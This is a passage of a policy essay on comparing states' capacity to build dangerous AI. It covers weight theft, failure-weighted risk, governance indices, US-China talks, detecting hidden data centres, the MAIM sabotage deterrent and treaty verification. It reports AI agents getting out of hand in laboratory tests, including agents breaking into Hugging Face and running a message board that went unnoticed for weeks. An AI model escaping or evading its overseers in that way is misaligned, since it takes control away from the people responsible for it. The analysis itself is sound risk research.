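A state can also acquire a closed model by stealing its weights. Copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways of attacking a company to get its weights. After a successful theft, two states would have the model, but every public ranking would still list it under one, and the victim might not know about the theft. Theft of know-how is even less visible and may be worth more in the long run. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Such documents can help someone train a model.

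Whether rented computing power gives a customer a lasting capability depends on what it rents. A foreign ministry that uses Claude over the internet loses access when Anthropic closes its account, as happened to customers everywhere in June. A developer that rents chips to train its own model keeps the weights when the contract ends. The chip provider's government can stop the training run before it finishes, but can't take back the weights afterwards. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

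### Does diffusion make the comparison pointless?

If almost any state can download, steal or rent a dangerous model, a list of the capable states will soon include nearly all of them and be of little use to a diplomat. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so on this view any comparison of states describes a temporary advantage. Pruet and colleagues treat this as one end of a range of possibilities, where very low barriers allow even small groups to develop destabilising military capabilities. At the other end, the important thresholds take far more computing power than anyone has yet invested, and only the United States and perhaps China can reach them. They don't claim to know which end is closer to the truth. They observe that the developers with the most computing power have reached important thresholds first, but that better algorithms have also brought very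 fast progress.

Those who want to compare states can reply that having a model is different from being able to run it at scale. If 16 chips can run 100 agents at once, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident would need 192 chips, and a million agents would need 160,000, more than were used to train Grok 4. Two states could have identical weights, but only one might have enough chips to run a million copies to search for software flaws or do AI research. Training the next model also takes many chips and engineers and a lot of electricity, and a state that relies on other developers' releases has to wait for them. It might wait a long time if the leading developers stopped publishing weights and protected them better.

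This reply works for dangers that depend on scale or on being first, but not for a model that could help a single group make a pathogen, because two servers are enough to run it. So many states would possess such a model that listing them would be nearly useless, but only a few would have developers who could release the next one or have it stolen.

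## Should safeguards and intentions enter the measure?

Five years before he created the Composite Index of National Capability, J. David Singer published a formula for how dangerous one state looks to another:

$$\text{threat perception} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 article by Singer and reports that defence analysts still use it. Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat is zero if either is zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, suggested that states hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have removed the capability. Greenhough argues that the fall of the Soviet Union eventually removed the intent instead.

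The formula works well for deliberate misuse, since a government that could attack its neighbours' power grids but doesn't want to is not much of a danger to them. It works badly for accidents, because a loss of control can happen without anyone intending it. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the formula would put intent at zero and give a threat of zero for an attack that happened.

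American policy documents also differ in whether they focus on an adversary or on managing a risk. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* compares two of them. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times, and 10.7 percent of its coded passages are about militarisation and 3.3 percent about regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares are 1.6 and 20.3 percent. A reader of the commission's report would look into China's intentions, while a reader of the order would also check the safeguards in American laboratories.

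### The chance that control fails

For accidents, one can replace intent with the chance that control fails. Let $b$ be the chance that a state builds a dangerous system in a given period, and $f$ the chance that it then loses control of it. The state's contribution to the danger is

$$d = b \times f$$

With invented numbers for three states, this gives:

| State | Chance of building the system | Chance of losing control of it | Contribution |
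|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

State A is more than twice as likely as B to build the system, but B is the greater danger. B could reduce the danger it poses to A's level without giving up any chips, by cutting its chance of failure from 20 to about 11 percent. C is the most careless of the three but poses little danger, because it will probably never have a system to lose control of. Under Sears's standard, which counts only capabilities, A would rank as the greatest threat.

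Intent can come back in as a second way for things to go wrong. If $m$ is the chance that someone deliberately uses the system to cause a catastrophe when control has not failed, then

$$d = b \times \left[1 - (1-f)(1-m)\right]$$

If $m$ is 1 percent for both A and B, A's contribution rises to about 0.054 and B's to about 0.083, so B still comes first.

Nobody can yet fill in such numbers for real states. No developer has lost control of a system able to cause a catastrophe, so there is no observed failure rate. The available substitutes are incident rates from tests, which are not rates of catastrophe. The rate was about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's test runs and about one in 12 in the British AI Security Institute's. These differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, mostly because the two institutions were testing different things in different conditions.

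A clean record would also be weak evidence that safeguards work. If a country's laboratories ran 100 projects without a disaster, the chance of disaster per project could still be as high as 3 percent, because a 3 percent chance would produce such a record about one time in twenty.

The two factors may also depend on each other, since a more capable system could be harder to control. A twofold error in estimating the chance of failure is enough to reverse the order. If A's true chance is 10 percent rather than 5, its contribution is 0.09 and it overtakes B. The failure-weighted measure still helps in deciding what to ask about each state, but anyone who publishes a ranking based on it would be making up the chances of failure, which matter most to the result.

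### The World Internet Conference assessment

Since the chance of failure is unknown, some researchers record what states have done to keep it low. They call this governance readiness, the extent to which a state has laws, institutions and procedures to deal with the risks of frontier models. The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 assesses it for 24 countries. They include the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not Russia, Pakistan, North Korea, Taiwan or the Netherlands.

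Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the programme behind the report. All eleven members of the writing group work at Chinese institutions. The experts and contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, and from European bodies such as the British Standards Institution, but nobody from an American AI developer.

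Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide six dimensions into 22 secondary indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. They use the answers to place a country in one of five tiers on each secondary indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. They treat tiers S and A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of all assessments in these two tiers, and the number of countries that reach them on the strongest and weakest indicator of each dimension.

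| Dimension | In tier S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24) | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and detecting anomalies (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international mechanisms (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
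| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Limits and controls on deployed systems (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Permissions and traceability for AI agents (8) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

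Countries do best at writing standards and joining international bodies, and worst at restricting systems and reporting what went wrong. High-income countries do much better overall than the others. The upper-middle-income group, which includes China, is at a similar level to the three poorer countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India).

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh link five of the 22 indicators to catastrophic and existential risks. Eleven countries reach tier S or A for safety research, about ten for independent verification, fewer than ten for adversarial testing, seven for cross-border warnings and five for controls on deployed systems. For each indicator, most of the countries therefore lack stable arrangements, though many of them have no developer that could build a dangerous system.

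The report does not give any country an overall score and warns against reading the results as a ranking. This is sensible, because adding up the tiers would let a good standards body compensate for having no way to shut a system down. The report also leaves out military AI, so its results can't be used to assess how safely a state has connected AI to its nuclear forces.

The tiers depend on some generous definitions. For laws and policies, a country reaches tier A with one rule and one regulatory action. A bill the legislature has received but not passed counts as the rule, and a regulator's meeting with a company about one of its products counts as the action. A country could therefore be rated as having "relatively stable arrangements" before it has any AI law. Rules from a single American state can count for the United States, and EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy.

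The researchers used only public information and answered "no" wherever they found no evidence, though they admit that an arrangement they could not find may still exist. A secretive government will therefore tend to look less prepared than it is. The assessment's cutoff was 31 August 2026, so it does not cover the White House Accord that six American companies signed four weeks later.

### Vulnerable states and careful companies

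The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index* rates how much at risk countries are, though its name might suggest a way to compare the threats they pose. It scores 163 countries on 109 indicators in eight categories, including quality of government, health, education and the environment. In the 2025/2026 edition, the countries most at risk are Yemen, Afghanistan, Haiti, South Sudan and Sudan, and those least at risk are Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Iceland.

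The index measures how badly a catastrophe would hurt a country, not how likely the country is to cause one. Its indicators include child mortality and routine vaccination, and none of the five countries at the top could train a frontier model. The index can still help estimate the size of the harm. Bolivia, with 13 doctors per 10,000 people, would probably detect an engineered pathogen later than Uruguay, which has 46. The delay would endanger other countries too, though it would not make Bolivia responsible for the pathogen.

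Ratings of companies focus more closely on the places where control could fail. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, has experts grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failed. None of the seven got higher than a D for its plans to keep very capable systems under control.

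These grades are more than a year old and partly reflect national norms. The institute pointed out that the index gives higher grades to companies that regulate themselves and share information, which is less common in China, where the state already regulates AI. A failing grade for DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that its models are more likely to escape control than Meta's.

Turning company grades into a grade for the state is also harder than it looks. Suppose that a state has three developers with chances of failure of 1, 1 and 10 percent. The average is 4 percent, but if the chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is

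$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 11.8\%$$

The two careful companies don't offset the risk from the careless one, so the worst grade is more informative about the state than the average. But the careless company might have the weakest models, and then its failure would matter less. Company grades, like governance readiness, therefore have to be considered together with what the company can build.

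### Do the documents lower the risk?

All of these ratings rely heavily on laws, institutions and published policies, because outsiders can find and count them. There is little evidence of how much these safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The experts in the Delphi study judged that cost-effective countermeasures could nearly halve the chance for several risks, but the study did not measure this effect.

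The incidents of 2026 don't settle whether safeguards should enter the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both had detailed safety policies, and the British government had one of the world's best-known testing institutes, yet all three reported that agents had got out of hand in their own tests. The policies may have failed, but without them the incidents might have been worse or never come to light.

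A proper test of whether readiness works would compare how often things go wrong in states with strong and weak safeguards, allowing for how many capable models each state runs. That requires incident reports, and only six of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for collecting them. Most of the countries least ready to collect these reports lack the data for the test.

Written commitments can also change quickly. Anthropic had pledged not to continue developing more capable models without adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it weakened this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, so a measure that counts documents might well have recorded the change as an improvement.

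In August, Anthropic nevertheless paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. So the company's pledges were not a reliable guide to what it would promise six months later or to what it would do. The new pledge's wording also complicates the failure-weighted measure, because if a company's caution depends on its lead, its chance of failure depends partly on how good its rivals are. A Chinese laboratory that catches up could raise the chance that an American one loses control, even if neither government wants that.

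### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to destroy humanity, so intent in Singer's sense is close to zero for both. The relevant intention is how much risk each would accept to get ahead.

American statements suggest that the United States intends to race. In late September 2026, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he said AI was almost entirely positive but had some negative sides that required great care. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he also rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology. The same day, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control.

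These speeches are about what one would expect from two governments that both want to win, and they do not show that only China wants to slow down. Xi called for preventing risks but did not promise to slow Chinese development. A state that is behind and cut off from the best chips has an interest in asking for cooperation whether or not it is worried about safety, and the leading state has an interest in refusing limits.

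Their actions are mixed as well. The US government has pressed for tests before release and once used legal powers that are still disputed to have two of the most advanced American models shut down. On 16 November it also announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips abroad, took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Trump has also suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

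China has written rules for generative AI and, more recently, for AI agents. In July it hosted the signing of a 29-country agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. But the Chinese state still funds its AI industry and pushes data centres towards domestic chips. Each government can cite safety measures while helping its companies build more capable systems.

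The same action can also look different to the other side. American officials could defend the chip rule as a way to keep dangerous systems from spreading. China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" with it and threatened countermeasures. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo quotes Chinese officials who, years before this dispute, saw American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". The chip rule is consistent with both readings, so an outsider who tried to score American intentions from it would have to choose between them.

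### The dialogue

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, which is more limited than an agreement to slow down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own.

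In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also reports his promise that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Such warnings could reduce the danger that one government mistakes an escaped AI agent for an attack.

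Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* reports that Trump spoke of expanding cooperation on AI, farm products and energy. According to Veja, the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

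Those details will largely determine how useful the channel is. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If that were the threshold, the break-in at Hugging Face might not have led to a call.

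Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now. The dialogue is therefore some evidence that both governments take accidents seriously, but hardly any evidence that either would give up a lead, or the chance of one, to prevent them.

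### The case for counting only capabilities

A realist would leave safeguards and intentions out of the measure. John Mearsheimer, for example, argues that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, which may change with the next leader or crisis. Capabilities take longer to build and are harder to fake. The Soviet case supports him better than it supports Singer's formula. Hostile intent may have disappeared in 1991, but Russia kept thousands of warheads, and Western governments worried about them again after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

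AI policy has been just as changeable. Biden's order that developers report their largest training runs lasted about fifteen months before Trump revoked it. A major American data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, so a measure that credited the United States for the order would have been out of date before a data centre approved on the same day had opened.

However, leaving out intentions can make a threat look larger than it is. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, calls the possibility that a state will not attack "half the threat equation". He points out that the Soviet arsenal grew from 3,322 warheads at the time of the Cuban missile crisis to about 45,000 in 1986, yet the Soviet Union never used them against the United States. Early in the Cold War, an American general offered to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear sites within a week, and President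 Kennedy later considered striking China's. Both ideas would have looked more reasonable to someone who counted only capabilities. Stigler acknowledges that he argues the sceptical side, because he thinks most writing on national security exaggerates threats.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* warns that if one country came close to building a transformative AI system, others might attack its data centres to keep it from gaining a lead they could never close. Publishing a list of states' capabilities without evidence about their intentions could make such an attack easier to justify.

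The realist argument about speed also fits chips better than models. Chinese developers overtake each other within months, and anyone can download an open-weight model in an afternoon. Some safeguards change slowly, because a government needs years to build a testing institute with experienced staff.

More importantly, the argument is about whether a state will choose to attack, so it gives no reason to ignore accidents. Someone who distrusts every promise from Washington and Beijing can still ask whether a laboratory isolates its test agents, how quickly it notices when one escapes, and whether anyone can switch off an escaped agent. An inspector could check these things without knowing what the government wants. Outsiders can rarely do so at present, because neither country has to let the other's inspectors in.

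## Could a state build dangerous AI without others noticing?

A government without inspectors in its rival's laboratories has to rely on what its intelligence services can see. In a method called "indicators and warning", analysts imagine a finished programme, list the steps it would have needed, pick out those that leave traces, and watch for changes. During the Cold War, Western analysts kept such lists for a Soviet attack, with items like troops leaving their barracks. A secret AI project would have to obtain chips; house, power and cool them; recruit researchers; and eventually test or use the model.

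A sign is useful only if it is more common with a secret project than without one:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{project})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no project})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 percent chance that a state has a secret AI project, and that a certain sign appears in 90 percent of cases with a project and 45 percent without. Seeing the sign raises the chance of a project to about 4 percent. Five independent signs of this quality would raise it to about 40 percent. But if all five have the same innocent cause, such as a company guarding its trade secrets, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

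### Missing chips

Smuggling gives some idea of how many AI chips could go unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were smuggled by the end of 2025. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be 1.2 million if the 300,000 were a quarter of it, and 375,000 if they were 80 percent. Epoch AI adjusts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then combines the result with a second estimate, based on the resale market inside China, to get a median of 660,000.

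Warehouse inspections can fail too. Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection.

Missing chips are weak evidence of a secret state project, because ordinary companies buy them too. One broker ordered $120 million worth of chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. An American official claims that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's best chips despite the export ban, according to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Even if this is true, the chips went to a company that publishes its models.

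Other purchases are just as ambiguous. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* suggests that longer waits for Chinese generators and transformers would be a sign that China is diverting them to its own data centres. But waits also get longer when data centre construction is increasing worldwide.

Customs records would become much less useful if China could make advanced chips itself. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that former ASML engineers had built a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A prototype is a long way from mass production, but this one fills nearly an entire factory floor, and the public learned of it only at the end of 2025, months after it was completed early that year.

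### How large a data centre could stay hidden?

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how Epoch AI measures chillers and cooling towers in satellite images to work out a site's power. Thermal cameras can also show whether the site is running, and DataCentreNews UK reports that one satellite company claims a thermal resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night.

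*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how this evidence weakens as sites get smaller. The last two columns of the table show how long a site would have to stay hidden to complete a training run, assuming, as before, that a chip runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for a run the size of GPT-4's | Time for one the size of Grok 4's |
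|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very large plant | 6 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for so small a building | 58 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 19 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 16 years | 400 years |

Most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more can be found if nobody tries to hide them. This threshold is based on a single open-source test, in which software classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better images and may do better.

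A site is harder to find if a state deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. A state could, for example, disguise the site as a cryptocurrency mine, which also draws a large, steady load. The United States alone has 137 known mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. The state could also generate its own power for the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

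A state may have better places to hide a large data center than the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting 100,000 H100-equivalents there would be technically feasible, and that they would be hard to detect once installed. But chips break down constantly during large training runs, and repairing them underwater is extremely difficult. A data center in a mine or an excavated cavity is easier to maintain, and one in an ordinary-looking industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there.

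Chip sales limit how large a hidden AI cluster could be. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips for the largest possible hidden cluster. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips is several times the number used to train Grok 4.

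The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could covertly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States and that Washington enforces its own side competently. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, so the diverted share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

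All these estimates are about hiding a building. A state may not need to hide one, because satellite images don't show whether a known data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to train an AI weapon. The American and Chinese governments could each hide a project inside a company's ordinary operations, which would explain the chips, electricity and heat.

### Signs around the laboratory

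Scientists sometimes reveal a secret programme when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, and his inference was sound because physicists normally published their results. AI companies now keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher who stops publishing has most likely changed employers. If a group of specialists disappeared from conferences, company websites and social media all at once, that would be stronger evidence of a secret programme.

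Secrecy around a site is even easier to overinterpret. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a huge military complex under construction near Beijing could conceal a data centre for building AI with general human-level abilities. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a programme would hide the evidence. That is true, but it means that finding nothing could never count against the idea, and armies have plenty of other reasons to build bunkers.

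A state may also keep the finished model secret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three ways China might handle a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In one of them, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

A sudden improvement in a state's cyberattacks might reveal that it has such a model. But better attacks don't show whose model the attackers used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. An analyst who saw only the attacks might have concluded that China had built a model this capable, when the attackers were using an American one. This sign also appears only after the model is in use.

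### Two mistakes from the Cold War

American intelligence has made large errors in both directions. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials estimated that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". Spy planes had found no large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the country, so there might have been missiles elsewhere. By September 1961 satellites had photographed much more of the country, and the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had about four ready for use, fewer than the United States had.

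The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce and then feared that the factories were producing it. An estimate of China's AI has the same weakness if it starts from how many chips China could have smuggled or how many its factories could make.

The West underestimated the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme, which had employed tens of thousands of people, only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain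 in 1989.

Missiles needed launch sites that a camera could recognise, but a fermenter for anthrax looks much like one for vaccines. A new data centre with 100,000 chips is more like a missile site, so satellites should keep anyone from overestimating the number of such centres for long. The work done inside a data centre is harder to detect, as it was at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. The best source on that work may be a defector or whistleblower, but other states can't count on one coming forward.

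### What official assessments say

In their unclassified Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also expected the Chinese military to use language models for deception and fake news. Both judgements concern AI as something a rival could use against the United States. They don't address whether a Chinese or American laboratory might lose control of a system, and the assessment excludes American laboratories because it covers only foreign threats.

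*Global Trends 2040*, a long-range outlook that the US National Intelligence Council issued in 2021, lists runaway AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the existential risks that people have created. It doesn't assess which states could cause such a catastrophe.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in October 2025 that MI5 was considering future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. This is unusual for a security service, because no enemy is behind the danger he described. The government's main method for ranking risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, handles such dangers poorly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. They note that some forecasts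 now put severe AI risks well above that likelihood, but a danger expected in 2030 would still be left out because it is more than two years away.

The documents that name particular states are mostly about national rivalry. Those that discuss a danger to everyone don't identify the states closest to causing it, though classified assessments may.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is an influential proposal for how states could use intelligence on rivals' AI to restrain each other. It describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

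Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and endanger everyone if it doesn't. Rivals would therefore act before it succeeded, starting with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model turns out badly. If that failed, they could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort bomb it. A government that expects this has little reason to start the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers already deter each other in this way, without needing a treaty.

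Everything depends on the rival noticing in time. The time it takes to detect the project, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage has to be shorter than the time the project needs to finish:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{sabotage}} < t_{\text{finish}}$$

They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems working as researchers design their own successors, and they suggest this could compress a decade of development into a year. At that speed, a rival that took six months to notice and respond would miss five years' worth of progress. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own servers, took about seven weeks to follow up on the first sign of its agents' message board.

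The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in a 2025 essay. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a recursion might begin as a software change in an existing data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by arguing that spying on AI companies is easy. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most of them it would take only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. That may have been true in early 2025. But they also want companies to protect their models from terrorists, and some of the measures that keep out thieves would also keep out the spies MAIM relies on.

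A false alarm could be worse than a missed project. If the United States had acted on the missile gap as MAIM recommends acting on AI, it would have attacked launch sites that mostly didn't exist. To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which actions lead to which responses, to develop cyberattacks so that bombing is unnecessary, and to build data centres far from cities. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is making a destabilising model. Such systems do not exist yet, and both sides would have to trust them.

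It is also doubtful that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that MAIM's proponents use as a model, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant but only delayed the programme. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, or build the next data centre underground. MAIM's proponents reply that building underground takes three to five times as long, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and leaves the project open to insiders, hackers and sabotage during construction. This argument is convincing for the world's largest supercomputer, but much less so for the sites of 10,000 chips that satellites might miss. MAIM would fail if better algorithms made such sites sufficient for building dangerous AI.

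### Verification by agreement

States could instead agree to let each other check their AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, which could cover the size of a training run, the safety tests applied or the uses of a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical because they expect each side to fear that the other is working in secret and to keep developing AI unless a treaty is backed by force.

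Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: preventing banned uses of known chips, tracking new chips, and finding chips hidden before the agreement began. They think the first two are manageable. Inspectors can watch a declared site and in the worst case cut its power, and so few companies make advanced chips that their output can be tracked from the factory. The hidden chips are the weak point, as they are under MAIM. But under an agreement an inspector can visit a suspicious building, and a mistake causes brief embarrassment rather than an act of war.

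A state could also hide chips at a declared site, in secret rooms or in parts of a data centre that supposedly contain none. To detect this, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests counting the chips in server rooms and searching for undeclared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that no method is foolproof and recommends combining several. If three methods each miss half of all violations and their failures are independent, together they miss one in eight. But the failures may not be independent, because a good cover story could defeat all three methods.

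*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses requiring states to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following thirty days. This schedule would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also give a state that wanted to cheat time to move chips into smaller sites.

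The most difficult choice is the size of training run to prohibit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the lowest limit in about a month, and it would look like an ordinary building with as much air conditioning as a supermarket. Exceeding the highest would take 100,000 chips more than nine months, which is much harder to hide, but that limit would permit a training run almost twice the size of Grok 4's. As training becomes more efficient, smaller runs could produce the same dangerous abilities, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit until it applied to sites too small for anyone to find.
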